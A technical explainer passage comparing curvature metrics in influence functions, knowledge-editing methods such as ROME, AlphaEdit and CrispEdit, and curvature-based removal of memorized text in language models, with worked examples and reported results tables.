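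Training took only about 370 steps (one pass through 5,900 examples in batches of 16), which may help explain why gradient similarity did so well. The unrolling formula implies that a short run acts like heavy damping, although Paulo and colleagues trained with Adam, whose metric isn't the identity.

LoRA gives another reason not to generalize from this result. It represents the change to a layer's weights as a product of two matrices, $BA$. Multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but divides $B$'s contribution to gradient similarity by 100 and multiplies $A$'s by 100. Gradient similarity and EKFAC may therefore agree under one scaling of the matrices but not under another.

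Paulo and colleagues also tested how well labels identify influential examples. At recognizing the bad advice in a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard scored 0.9998 and EKFAC scored 0.9171, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet removing the examples that EKFAC selected reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard selected. This is a reason for caution about the grammar results, because the metric that best finds labeled examples may not be the one that best finds influential ones.

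Another of their findings, that models differ, depends more heavily on one metric. Rankings from different model families had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some correlations were negative on the other two datasets. Rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Retraining supported the finding, since a model's own scores usually worked best for filtering its data.

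But for speed, Paulo and colleagues used only gradient similarity in this comparison. They found no clear sign that models from the same family agree more, and acknowledge that this might be due to how they compute influence. Computing EKFAC scores for the same models could help determine whether it is.

### Changing the behavior being measured

An influence score also depends on the query's gradient, which can matter as much as the metric. In the earlier example with curvature $\mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$, the two training examples scored 2 and 0.1. If we query a different behavior, with gradient $(0.01, 1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, the scores become 0.02 and 0.1, so the ranking reverses even though the metric is the same.

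Influence functions usually measure how training data affects the loss for a particular response. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead measured its effect on activity along a direction inside the model that represents a concept, such as an "evil" persona. They used EKFAC as the curvature matrix for both measures.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples, including dangerous medical advice and insecure code. Across the datasets and traits, filtering the data by the concept-based scores and retraining changed misalignment more effectively than doing so with the standard scores. On three of the four datasets, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45.

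For one violent response about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by their features. Under the standard score, the top groups were about generic subjects such as legal terms, tax relief and food. Under the concept score, they included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Someone who saw only the standard results might conclude that the model had learned its behavior from irrelevant text, or that the metric was at fault. In this case, changing the query was enough to produce a very different description of the influential examples.

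(Kowal and colleagues also report that the top concept-based feature had nearly 2,000 times the influence of the top standard feature. That ratio doesn't mean much, because one score measures a change in internal activity and the other a change in loss. Doubling the length of the concept vector would double the ratio.)

Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar dependence on the query. For quantifiers, wh-islands and facts, ranking sentences by their influence on the correct answer alone gave similar results to ranking them by their influence on the difference between the right and wrong answers. For reflexives and negative polarity, using the correct answer alone turned up far fewer sentences with the property. A study that compares metrics using only correct answers could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that uses pairs of right and wrong answers.

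Kowal and colleagues also tested faster scores that replace the curvature matrix with the identity. These scores were competitive when the training data resembled the evaluation questions, but sometimes failed when the harmful examples were faulty solutions to math problems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because the faster scores also ignore how weight changes on one input affect activity on another.

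The choice of layers can also matter. Kowal and colleagues' main results use every self-attention layer but leave out the MLP layers, which need much more memory. They tested scores computed from only every fifth or sixth layer. These scores generally had a correlation above 0.9 with scores from all layers, but the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 for the medical and math data.

### Which findings hold across metrics?

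The finding with the broadest support is that influential text often does not state the fact in question. This holds under EKFAC and TrackStar in large models, and under all three curvature choices in small ones. Retraining without the relevant sentences also supports it. The exact mix of sentences is less certain, especially the share of very short fragments, because every comparison kept the unit-length scaling.

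The claim that harmful training examples differ in their effects also looks stable across metrics for the fine-tuned models that Paulo and colleagues studied. With both metrics, they found groups of examples whose removal changed the model in the predicted direction. Lists of individual examples are much less dependable, since even two ways of applying the same curvature matrix can rank them differently. The metric also affects how often influential text contains a grammatical construction, as the wh-island results show.

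These comparisons don't establish whether influence really becomes more abstract as models grow. Sindlinger and colleagues saw a related pattern for reflexives, where models trained on more text relied less on direct examples and more on related constructions. But they classified those constructions using K-FAC alone, and their largest model had less than 1% as many parameters as Grosse and colleagues' largest.

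These comparisons also don't test the claim that reasoning draws on procedural documents. Grammar and simple facts are poor substitutes for reasoning, because a document can demonstrate a procedure without sharing any names or distinctive words with the query. TrackStar's advantage on facts and K-FAC's on grammar therefore give little reason to expect either to be better at finding the documents that reasoning draws on.

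## How does the choice of metric decide what a model edit changes and spares?

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly, whereas influence scores predict how the model would respond to different training data. Editing methods search for the smallest weight change that produces a new answer, so the metric that defines "smallest" determines which of the model's other answers change.

### The smallest change that writes a fact

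The best-known methods edit a language model's MLP layers. Each ends with a weight matrix $W$, which turns a vector of activations $k$ into an output $Wk$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced an editing method called ROME, treats this matrix as a lookup table, where $k$ is a *key* that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and $Wk$ is a *value* that holds facts about it.

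ROME first uses gradient descent to find a value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then computes the weight change $\Delta W$ that maps the subject's key $k^*$ to $v^*$ while disturbing the layer's outputs on ordinary text as little as possible. The average squared disturbance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta W k\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top),\qquad C = \mathbb{E}[kk^\top],$$

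where the average runs over keys from a reference text, usually Wikipedia. Editing papers call $C$ the key covariance. It is the same matrix as K-FAC's input factor $A$, and it acts as a metric on each row of $\Delta W$.

Let $r = v^* - Wk^*$ be the change that the edit has to make at its own key. The rows of $\Delta W$ don't interact, so we can take one row $d$, which has to satisfy $d^\top k^* = r_i$. Minimizing $d^\top C d$ under that condition, with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, gives $2Cd = \mu k^*$. So $d$ is a multiple of $C^{-1}k^*$, and the condition determines which multiple. Stacking the rows gives ROME's formula, and multiplying it by any other key $k$ gives the side effect on that key:

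$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*},\qquad \Delta W k = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}\;r.$$

The last fraction is the share of the edit that carries over to $k$. Its numerator has the same form as an influence score, because $k$ is the gradient of one of the layer's outputs with respect to the weights that feed that output.

Suppose $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, so that the first activation is typically much larger than the second on ordinary text, and the edited key is $(1, 1)$. With $C$ as the metric, the edit changes the layer's output for the common key $(1, 0)$ by about 1% as much as for the edited key, and for the rare key $(0, 1)$ by about 99% as much. With the Euclidean metric, both figures are 50%. Both edits store the new fact exactly, but the Euclidean edit changes the layer's output on typical text about five times as much.

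ROME's result also doesn't depend on the units of the activations. The ReLU's scaling symmetry lets us multiply the first activation by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10. The edited key becomes $(10, 1)$, the common key becomes $(10, 0)$ and $C$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(10000, 1)$. ROME's spillovers stay at 0.01 and 0.99. The Euclidean spillovers change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.99 and 0.01, so they now fall almost entirely on the common key.

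However, $C$ measures how heavily the reference text uses a direction, which may differ from how much that direction matters. If the rare key is used for arithmetic and the reference text contains little arithmetic, ROME gives little weight to preserving arithmetic.

### A penalty or a prohibition

ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, that writes thousands together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, both methods balance the same two goals, but ROME requires the new values exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise. With the edited keys as the columns of $K$ and the requested changes as the columns of $R$, MEMIT minimizes

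$$\lVert\Delta W K - R\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top),\quad\text{which gives}\quad \Delta W = RK^\top(KK^\top + \lambda C)^{-1}.$$

For a single fact, the penalty $\lambda$ only weakens the edit. At $\lambda = 1$ in the example, the edited key gets 50% of the requested change, the rare key 50% and the common key 0.5%, which are the same ratios as ROME's. With many facts, $\lambda$ also affects which facts the method writes fully and which it writes only partly.

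*AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. It allows changes only in the *null space* of $C$, the directions in which the reference keys have no component. In the example, if AlphaEdit treats the first activation as outside the null space, the output for the common key doesn't change at all, and the output for the rare key changes exactly as much as the output for the edited key. Among the permitted changes, the method favors those with a small Euclidean length.

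A covariance matrix estimated from millions of tokens rarely has eigenvalues that are exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats every eigenvalue below a threshold as zero. The threshold makes the result depend on units again. Dividing the first activation by 100 turns $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$, and a threshold of 0.1 then permits changes to the activation that ordinary text uses most.

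### How edits damage a model

A single edit usually does little visible harm, but the side effects accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, by writing 2,000 facts one after another into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Accuracy on neighboring facts fell continuously under both methods, though MEMIT lost only about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

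In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) attribute lost abilities to how far the edited matrix drifts. They measured drift with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. By the end of a long series of edits to GPT2-XL, this norm had grown by 317% under ROME and 61% under MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. To limit this drift, they restrict each edit to fewer dimensions, and they report that this preserves over 70% of the model's general abilities.

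Growth of 317% is a bad sign under almost any metric, but the L1 norm is a poor guide to damage when comparing smaller changes. In the two-activation example, the Euclidean edit has weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and ROME's has weights $(0.01, 0.99)$, per unit of $r$. Both have an L1 norm of 1, but the Euclidean edit disturbs typical outputs five times as much.

Three papers from 2026 instead examine the metric inside the editing formula. Their conclusions sound incompatible: $C$ comes from the wrong text, $C$ itself is the problem, and the curvature of the loss should replace $C$.

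### Is the reference text wrong?

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, argue that the reference distribution determines which abilities survive. They begin by proving that nothing else about the K-FAC metric can matter to an editor like ROME. The full K-FAC metric $A \otimes G$ has an input factor $A$ and an output factor $G$, which records how sensitive the model is to each of the layer's outputs. It gives a weight change the squared length $\mathrm{tr}(G\,\Delta W A\,\Delta W^\top)$. The claim is that the shortest change satisfying $\Delta W K = R$ is

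$$\Delta W^* = R\,(K^\top A^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top A^{-1},$$

whatever $G$ is. Any other change that writes the same facts equals $\Delta W^* + \delta$, where $\delta K = 0$. Expanding its squared length gives the squared length of $\Delta W^*$, plus the squared length of $\delta$, plus a cross term $2\,\mathrm{tr}(G\,\Delta W^* A\,\delta^\top)$. But $\Delta W^* A$ ends in $K^\top$, so the cross term contains $K^\top\delta^\top = (\delta K)^\top = 0$. Adding $\delta$ therefore can't make the change shorter.

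This is easier to see when $G$ is diagonal. Each output then has its own row of weights and its own requirement to meet, and $G$ just multiplies the penalty for changing that row by a positive constant. Among the changes that meet the requirement, the same one therefore has the smallest penalty whatever the constant is.

The remaining factor, $A = C$, depends only on which text supplies the keys. In the terms that Kwon and colleagues use, choosing a reference distribution is choosing a metric. They tested this by changing the text and keeping the formula. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, these were the scores on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and HumanEval (programming problems):

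| Text used to estimate $C$ | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Usual Wikipedia sample | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia from another collection | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| The model's pretraining mixture | 48.5 | 23.8 |

For math, the pretraining mixture helped much more than a different Wikipedia sample. For programming, the other Wikipedia sample gave nearly all of the improvement, which weakens the explanation that Wikipedia lacks code. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so noise may account for part of this result. The pretraining mixture also lowered the success rate of the edits from 83% to 79%.

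Kwon and colleagues then dropped external text. Their method, MOIR, gives the model one random token, lets it continue the text, and estimates $C$ from 100,000 texts generated this way. They use a random token because more than half of the texts that OLMo-2 generated from its usual starting marker began with the same chat-formatting marker. MOIR did about as well as the pretraining mixture at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, OLMo-2 solved at most 5% of the math problems, whichever reference text they used.

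Qwen3-8B solved 88.2% of the math problems before editing. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, it solved 79.9% with MOIR's covariance and 10.9% with Wikipedia's. The choice of covariance made almost no difference on OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, because AlphaEdit preserved their math ability with either one.

MOIR's edits also succeeded less often on Qwen3-8B. In the 10,000-edit version of the test, the success rates were 47% with MOIR and 62% with Wikipedia. A stricter constraint would produce the same pattern of weaker edits and less damage, whatever text it came from. But strictness can't explain everything, as a test with 5,000 edits written one after another shows:

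| Qwen3-8B, AlphaEdit | Edit success (%) | Neighboring facts correct (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 81.4 | 57.3 | 0.2 |
| MOIR | 85.3 | 36.9 | 56.5 |

Here MOIR wrote more facts and saved most of the math, but it disturbed neighboring facts more. Kwon and colleagues describe the gain as wider coverage rather than a redistribution of protection, but the middle column looks at least partly like redistribution. Wikipedia is mostly encyclopedic facts, and a covariance computed from it protects those facts better.

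### Is the covariance itself the problem?

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing $C$ with the identity. Kwon and colleagues cite it in a discussion of damaged abilities, but it concerns a different failure. When an editor writes several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and headquarters, the model may repeat them in the original wording but fail when a user asks for them as an instruction.

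Changing the wording shifts the key slightly, from $k^*$ to $k^* + \delta$, and the edit turns this shift into an output error $\Delta W\delta$. Liu and colleagues compared that error with the amount of random noise the model could tolerate in the edited value. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the tolerance was about 93 for isolated edits but only 23 for joint edits to one subject. The error was 26.1 with the covariance as the metric and 17.4 with the identity, so only the identity kept the error below the joint-edit limit of 23.

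They explain that $C^{-1}$ magnifies shifts in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. In the two-activation example, a shift of $(0, 0.2)$ produces an error of 0.198 under $C$, compared with 0.1 under the Euclidean metric. But a shift of $(0.2, 0)$ produces an error of only 0.002 under $C$, and still 0.1 under the Euclidean metric. Whether $C$ helps therefore depends on the direction in which rewording moves the key.

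Their mathematical argument doesn't settle this. It concludes that the error is large when the shift is orthogonal to the edited keys under $C^{-1}$, or $K^\top C^{-1}\delta \approx 0$. But the error is $RK^\top(C + KK^\top)^{-1}\delta$, which would be close to zero under that assumption. The case for a covariance trap therefore rests on the measurements, where replacing $C$ with the identity can change the overall strength of the penalty as well as its shape.

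Liu and colleagues also argue that $C$ is unnecessary for protecting other facts, because keys for different subjects are already nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.04. This is plausible for a few edits, but small overlaps add up over thousands. If 3,000 edits each changed the output for an unrelated key by 4% as much as a full edit, in independent directions, the total change would be about 2.2 times that of a full edit.

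The complete method, RoSE, combines the identity metric with training on many wordings of each fact. On instruction-style questions, it raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 75.5% to 86.7%. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 63.3%, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier method. Removing either component lowered the success rate. These results support using the identity metric when a model must recall a subject's new facts in different wordings, but the experiments didn't test math or programming, where MOIR found the damage.

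### Measuring damage by the loss

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the model on new facts while requiring its behavior on a reference dataset to stay nearly constant. It measures the change in behavior with the Bregman divergence that Bae and colleagues used for influence functions. This divergence has zero slope at the original weights even if training hadn't converged, whereas bounding the change in the reference loss with the Hessian would require a model at a minimum of that loss. Averaged over the reference data, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 d^\top G_{\text{cap}}\,d$ for a small weight change $d$, where $G_{\text{cap}}$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) on that data.

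CrispEdit sorts the eigenvectors of this matrix by curvature. It removes those with the highest curvature, enough to account for a chosen fraction of the total, and projects every fine-tuning step onto the rest. For large models it uses K-FAC, where each direction pairs an input eigenvector with an output eigenvector and has a curvature equal to the product of their eigenvalues.

Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, CrispEdit's exact null space contains AlphaEdit's. If $\Delta W k = 0$ for every reference key, the layer's outputs on the reference data stay the same, so the model's outputs do too, and the change has zero length under the GGN. CrispEdit's null space can also contain changes that AlphaEdit excludes, because some changes to a layer's outputs don't affect the model's outputs.

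This proof covers exact null spaces, whereas both methods use thresholds. Suppose a layer's input eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and its output eigenvalues are 10 and 0.01. The four products are:

| | Sensitive output (10) | Insensitive output (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Common input (100) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Rare input (1) | 10 | 0.01 |

If CrispEdit removes 99% of the curvature and AlphaEdit treats only the rare input as free, CrispEdit forbids any change to the sensitive output's column, and AlphaEdit forbids any change to the common input's row. Each method then permits a change that the other forbids, so neither is simply stricter.

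The cleanest comparison of metrics uses a network small enough to compute its curvature exactly. Ikram and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, to 99% accuracy on MNIST digits, then fine-tuned it on FashionMNIST clothing while trying to preserve its digit accuracy. They projected the same kind of gradient step using five matrices and tried many thresholds for each. The Hessian gave the best trade-off between the two tasks. The GGN came close, K-FAC and EKFAC matched the GGN reasonably well, and the activation covariance did clearly worse. Since only the projection changed, this is good evidence that the output side of the metric can matter, although the experiment used one small network and tested learning a whole new task rather than editing individual facts.

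For language models, they wrote 3,000 facts from each of three datasets into LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The edited model answered questions freely, with or without a short instruction to answer, and another model graded the answers. Adam-NSCL, in the table, also projects gradient steps but uses the activation covariance. The original model scored 69.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 73.5% on GSM8K.

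| Dataset | Method | Edits correct, with instruction (%) | Edits correct, bare question (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| | Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 39.5 |
| | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| | Adam-NSCL | 19.1 | 1.7 | 68.6 | 16.5 |
| | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
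| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| | Adam-NSCL | 13.6 | 3.4 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 |

CrispEdit preserved the original abilities almost completely. The small gains on GSM8K are within the noise, because each score uses 200 questions. CrispEdit wrote facts less reliably than the paper's summary suggests. On bare questions, AlphaEdit did better on two of the three datasets, by more than 45 points on WikiBigEdit.

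Adam-NSCL's losses on GSM8K fit the point about thresholds, because a covariance constraint that simply permitted fewer changes than a curvature constraint should have done less damage. Ikram and colleagues say that AlphaEdit can write the facts only with a threshold so loose that its null space becomes a poor approximation. CrispEdit also differs from AlphaEdit in more than the metric, since it fine-tunes five layers together, while AlphaEdit computes each layer's update from a formula.

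Settings may matter as much as the choice of method. In the MOIR experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 66.4% on GSM8K after 5,000 CounterFact edits made by AlphaEdit with a Wikipedia covariance. In the table above, a closely related model fell to 37.5% after 3,000 edits. Kwon and colleagues tuned the threshold for each model, while Ikram and colleagues used an editing library's recommended settings.

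CrispEdit also complicates the argument about reference text, because its curvature came from Wikipedia too, yet the model kept its math ability. As few as 100 reference samples preserved most abilities, while fine-tuning without the projection did much more damage. So small a sample of Wikipedia can hardly cover mathematics. Perhaps the model uses the sharpest directions for nearly all text, so any reasonable sample would reveal them.

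### When the output side matters

MOIR's proof that $G$ drops out is compatible with CrispEdit's reliance on $G$. The proof assumes that the layer's target output at every edited key is already set. ROME sets these targets when it searches for $v^*$, before the metric enters the calculation. CrispEdit never sets them, since its fine-tuning only has to produce the right answer, and many different layer outputs would do that.

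Suppose a layer has two outputs, and the model gives the new answer if their sum rises by 1. The model's other behavior is much more sensitive to the second output, with $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$. If the editor requests a change of 0.5 in each output, $G$ can't affect the weight update, as Kwon and colleagues prove. If the editor requires only that the sum rise by 1, the smallest update under this metric changes the first output by about 0.99 and the second by about 0.01. Its squared length is about 25 times smaller than that of the update with equal changes. In this example, $C$ determines which inputs the edit affects, and $G$ determines how the change is divided between the outputs.

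The output factor $G$ would also matter under a soft penalty. If we add it to MEMIT's penalty in the two-activation example, with $\lambda = 1$ and the same $G$, the first output gets 50% of its requested change and the second only 1%. MEMIT's formula doesn't depend on $G$ because its objective doesn't include $G$. The proof applies to MEMIT only in the limit where the penalty vanishes.

A better reference text can improve ROME-style editing, but it can't correct a badly chosen target $v^*$. The search for $v^*$ uses its own metric. In the MOIR experiments, that search included an ordinary weight-decay term, which makes distance in the layer's output space partly Euclidean.

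### The same edit in another language

Spillover is sometimes useful, since someone who corrects a fact in English probably wants the correction to hold in German too. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured how far edits written in English carry over to the same facts in other languages. For ROME, the share of an edit that carries over is the spillover fraction from earlier, with the English key as $k^*$ and the translated key as $k$. Two keys can be similar under the Euclidean metric but far apart under $C^{-1}$, and only the comparison under $C^{-1}$ predicts how much of the edit carries over.

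In Llama-3.1-8B, this share peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12, and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. Changing the reference text would change $C$ and therefore these numbers, but wouldn't solve most of the problem.

The edit that a language needs may point in a different direction from the English one. Let $r_1$ be the change that the English edit writes and $r_2$ the change that a native edit would write. If $\alpha$ is the share that arrives, the error is $r_2 - \alpha r_1$. Verma and colleagues split $r_2$ into a multiple $\gamma r_1$ and a remainder $r_\perp$ at right angles to it, which gives

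$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix $C$ affects only $\alpha$. At layer 20, the averages for German were $\alpha = 0.21$, $\gamma = 0.47$ and a relative remainder of 0.91. With these averages, the first term is about 0.07 and the second about 0.83. Even a metric that made $\alpha$ equal to $\gamma$ would shorten the error by only about 4%.

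Verma and colleagues also trained the model to give translated facts similar internal representations. This raised the German share from 0.21 to 0.86, but the German success rate fell from 73% to 61%. In Urdu, the share rose from 0.02 to 0.52 and the success rate rose from 47% to 59%. The success rate is a rough measure because it is based on how often the new answer is more probable than the old one. Before this training, it was higher in German than in English, even though the edit was made in English. Still, the results fit the algebra, in which a larger share can't supply the missing direction.

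(Here "at right angles" refers to the Euclidean metric on the layer's outputs. An output metric such as $G$ would give a different split, and might show that some of the remainder hardly affects the answer.)

### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

ROME's developers built it to study how models store knowledge, not to make large-scale updates. If changing a layer changes the fact a model recalls, it seems natural to conclude that the layer held the fact. To choose a layer, researchers often use *causal tracing*. They add noise to the subject's representation until the model no longer gives the answer, then restore the activations one layer at a time and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

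*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) directly compared tracing with editing and found that the layer where tracing locates a fact is not necessarily the best place to edit it. The paper disputes the inference that a fact is stored wherever an edit succeeds. A successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary or the best available, or that editing works better where tracing gives a stronger signal.

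For any nonzero key and any requested value, ROME's formula produces a weight change that maps the key to the value. The formula works equally well in a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact. If the answer changes after the edit, that shows only that the layer's output can influence the answer, not that the layer stored the fact.

Recent experiments on two closely related models illustrate this. Kwon and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where 83% of 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits succeeded. Ikram and colleagues edited layers 19 to 23 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and got 79% on the same dataset after a short instruction. The methods and grading differ, so the percentages can't be used to rank the locations. Editing worked at both locations, but it would be odd to conclude that the facts were stored in both.

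Verma and colleagues revisited the question with 82 facts, choosing for each the layer where the English and native edits agreed best. That layer varied widely across facts, and the remainder was still 0.77 to 0.80 of the English edit's length. They describe the edited layer as where these methods write, which may not be where the model stores the fact. They also don't take poor transfer as proof that the model keeps a separate copy of a fact for each language, since the languages may share representations that this kind of edit doesn't reach.

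What an edit leaves unchanged is equally weak evidence of how the model stores facts. ROME's edits work in one direction, so teaching a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark doesn't teach it to name the Space Needle when asked for that landmark. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* concludes that the model stores the two statements separately. But the formula changes the response to one key, and to other keys in proportion to their similarity to it under $C^{-1}$, so the answer to a reversed question with a dissimilar key would stay the same however the model had learned the fact. In the two-activation example, the edit barely changes the response to the common key under one metric and moves it halfway under the other. The network is the same in both cases, so the separation under $C$ can't be evidence that the network stored the two facts separately.

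## Can loss curvature separate memorized from general parts of the weights?

CrispEdit protects a model's abilities by writing new facts mainly into low-curvature directions. Merullo and colleagues studied what those directions do by setting the weights' components along them to zero. The edited language models recited far less of their training text but still solved most logic problems. Merullo and colleagues concluded that curvature can separate the parts of the weights that support recitation from the parts that support general abilities.

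### Why a memory can be sharp for one example and flat on average

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 texts. One direction in its weights supports grammar, which every text uses, and another supports only the recitation of a single memorized text. Along the grammar direction, each text's loss has a curvature of 1, so the average is also 1. Along the other direction, the memorized text's loss has a curvature of 100 because a small step ruins the recitation, but the other 999 texts are unaffected, so the average is only 0.1.

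This average can't distinguish a memory from a general skill that few texts involve. If only one text in 1,000 involved long division, a direction used only for long division could look as flat as one used only for a memory.

*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) provides some of the evidence that memorized examples are individually sharp. It measures the loss's curvature with respect to the input rather than the weights, averaged over training. Merullo and colleagues consider the difference unimportant here, but their method uses the Fisher matrix of the finished model, which is small wherever the model is nearly certain. A passage that the model recites confidently may therefore add little curvature, even when the loss is computed on that passage alone.

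*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that input curvature could show when an image generator had started to memorize, but not how often the generator copied a particular image.

### How the edit works

Merullo and colleagues edited weight matrices in the MLP layers of OLMo-2, an open language model. For each matrix $W$, they followed four steps:

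1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of its training text and compute the K-FAC input factor $A$ and output factor $G$, using labels sampled from the model.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both factors, $U_A$ and $U_G$, and rotate the weights into that basis: $C = U_G^\top W U_A$. Each entry $C_{ij}$ is the amount of $W$ that lies along one pair of output and input directions.
3. Rank the entries by curvature, which is the product of the two eigenvalues, and keep the highest until they account for 60% of the total.
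4. Set the other entries of $C$ to zero and rotate back.

They applied this to two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 7-billion-parameter model. No step of the method requires a list of memorized passages, but *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, the company behind the research, says the researchers used a small set of known memorized passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

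### Singular values do almost as well

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the most informative comparison because it uses no curvature and no data. It splits a matrix into directions ordered by Euclidean size, and the SVD edit deletes the smallest. Merullo and colleagues also compared both methods with BalancedSubnet (BSN), which uses examples of the text to be forgotten to learn which weights to switch off.

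They tested the edits on memorized passages from Dolma, the model's training corpus, and on famous historical quotes that were not used to fit any of the edits. Strict recall is the percentage of passages that the model completes exactly when it always picks the most probable next token. Loose recall allows small differences. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Model | Edit | Dolma, strict (%) | Quotes, strict (%) | Quotes, loose (%) | Perplexity |
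|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 19.0 |
| | BSN | 6.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 23.6 |
| | K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| | SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 30.4 | 22.5 |
| 1B | None | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 23.2 |
| | BSN | 3.0 | 57.0 | 66.0 | 25.4 |
| | K-FAC | 2.8 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.5 |
| | SVD | 3.2 | 39.6 | 48.5 | 26.9 |

Both K-FAC and SVD generalized to unseen quotes much better than BSN. On the 7B model, K-FAC and SVD differ in strict recall by about seven quotes out of 512, which is well within the noise. K-FAC has a clearer advantage in loose recall, and its 12-point lead in strict recall on the 1B model is too large to be chance.

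The comparison between K-FAC and SVD doesn't isolate the choice of basis, because Merullo and colleagues tuned each method separately. For the 7B model, the best SVD edit changed all three MLP matrices in layer 21, while the K-FAC edit changed two matrices in each of three later layers. The comparison is fair as a test of two editing methods, but the difference in their results might come from the layers rather than the curvature.

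The vision experiment is better controlled because both methods worked best on the same two layers. Merullo and colleagues trained ViT-Base, an image classifier, with random labels on 10% of its training images. An edit that removes memorization should make the model output the true labels for those images instead of the random ones.

| Edit | Random labels still given (%) | True labels given instead (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
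|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| SVD | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| K-FAC | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

K-FAC was clearly better here because it removed as much memorization as SVD and left a more accurate classifier. But SVD still produced most of the effect without using curvature information.

Exact recitation may be lost partly because it is fragile. If an edit left each token of a passage with a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the model would complete only 9% of 48-token passages and 4% of 64-token ones. (The paper gives both lengths for the Dolma passages.) Fragility can't be the whole explanation, because BSN raised perplexity more than K-FAC did on the 7B model but left 60% of the quotes intact. A random edit that raised perplexity by the same amount would be a useful control.

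The K-FAC edit suppresses recitation in these tests, but it raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%. It also doesn't completely erase the memorized text. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and the increase was almost the same with SVD.

Always picking the most probable token is also a lenient test. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) generated 21 outputs per prompt with several decoding methods and counted a passage as recovered if any output came close to it. Even after their best five-update edit, 24% of the passages remained recoverable in an earlier OLMo model. They didn't test the K-FAC edit, so its 3.4% recall on Dolma could be much higher by this standard.

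### From logic to recitation

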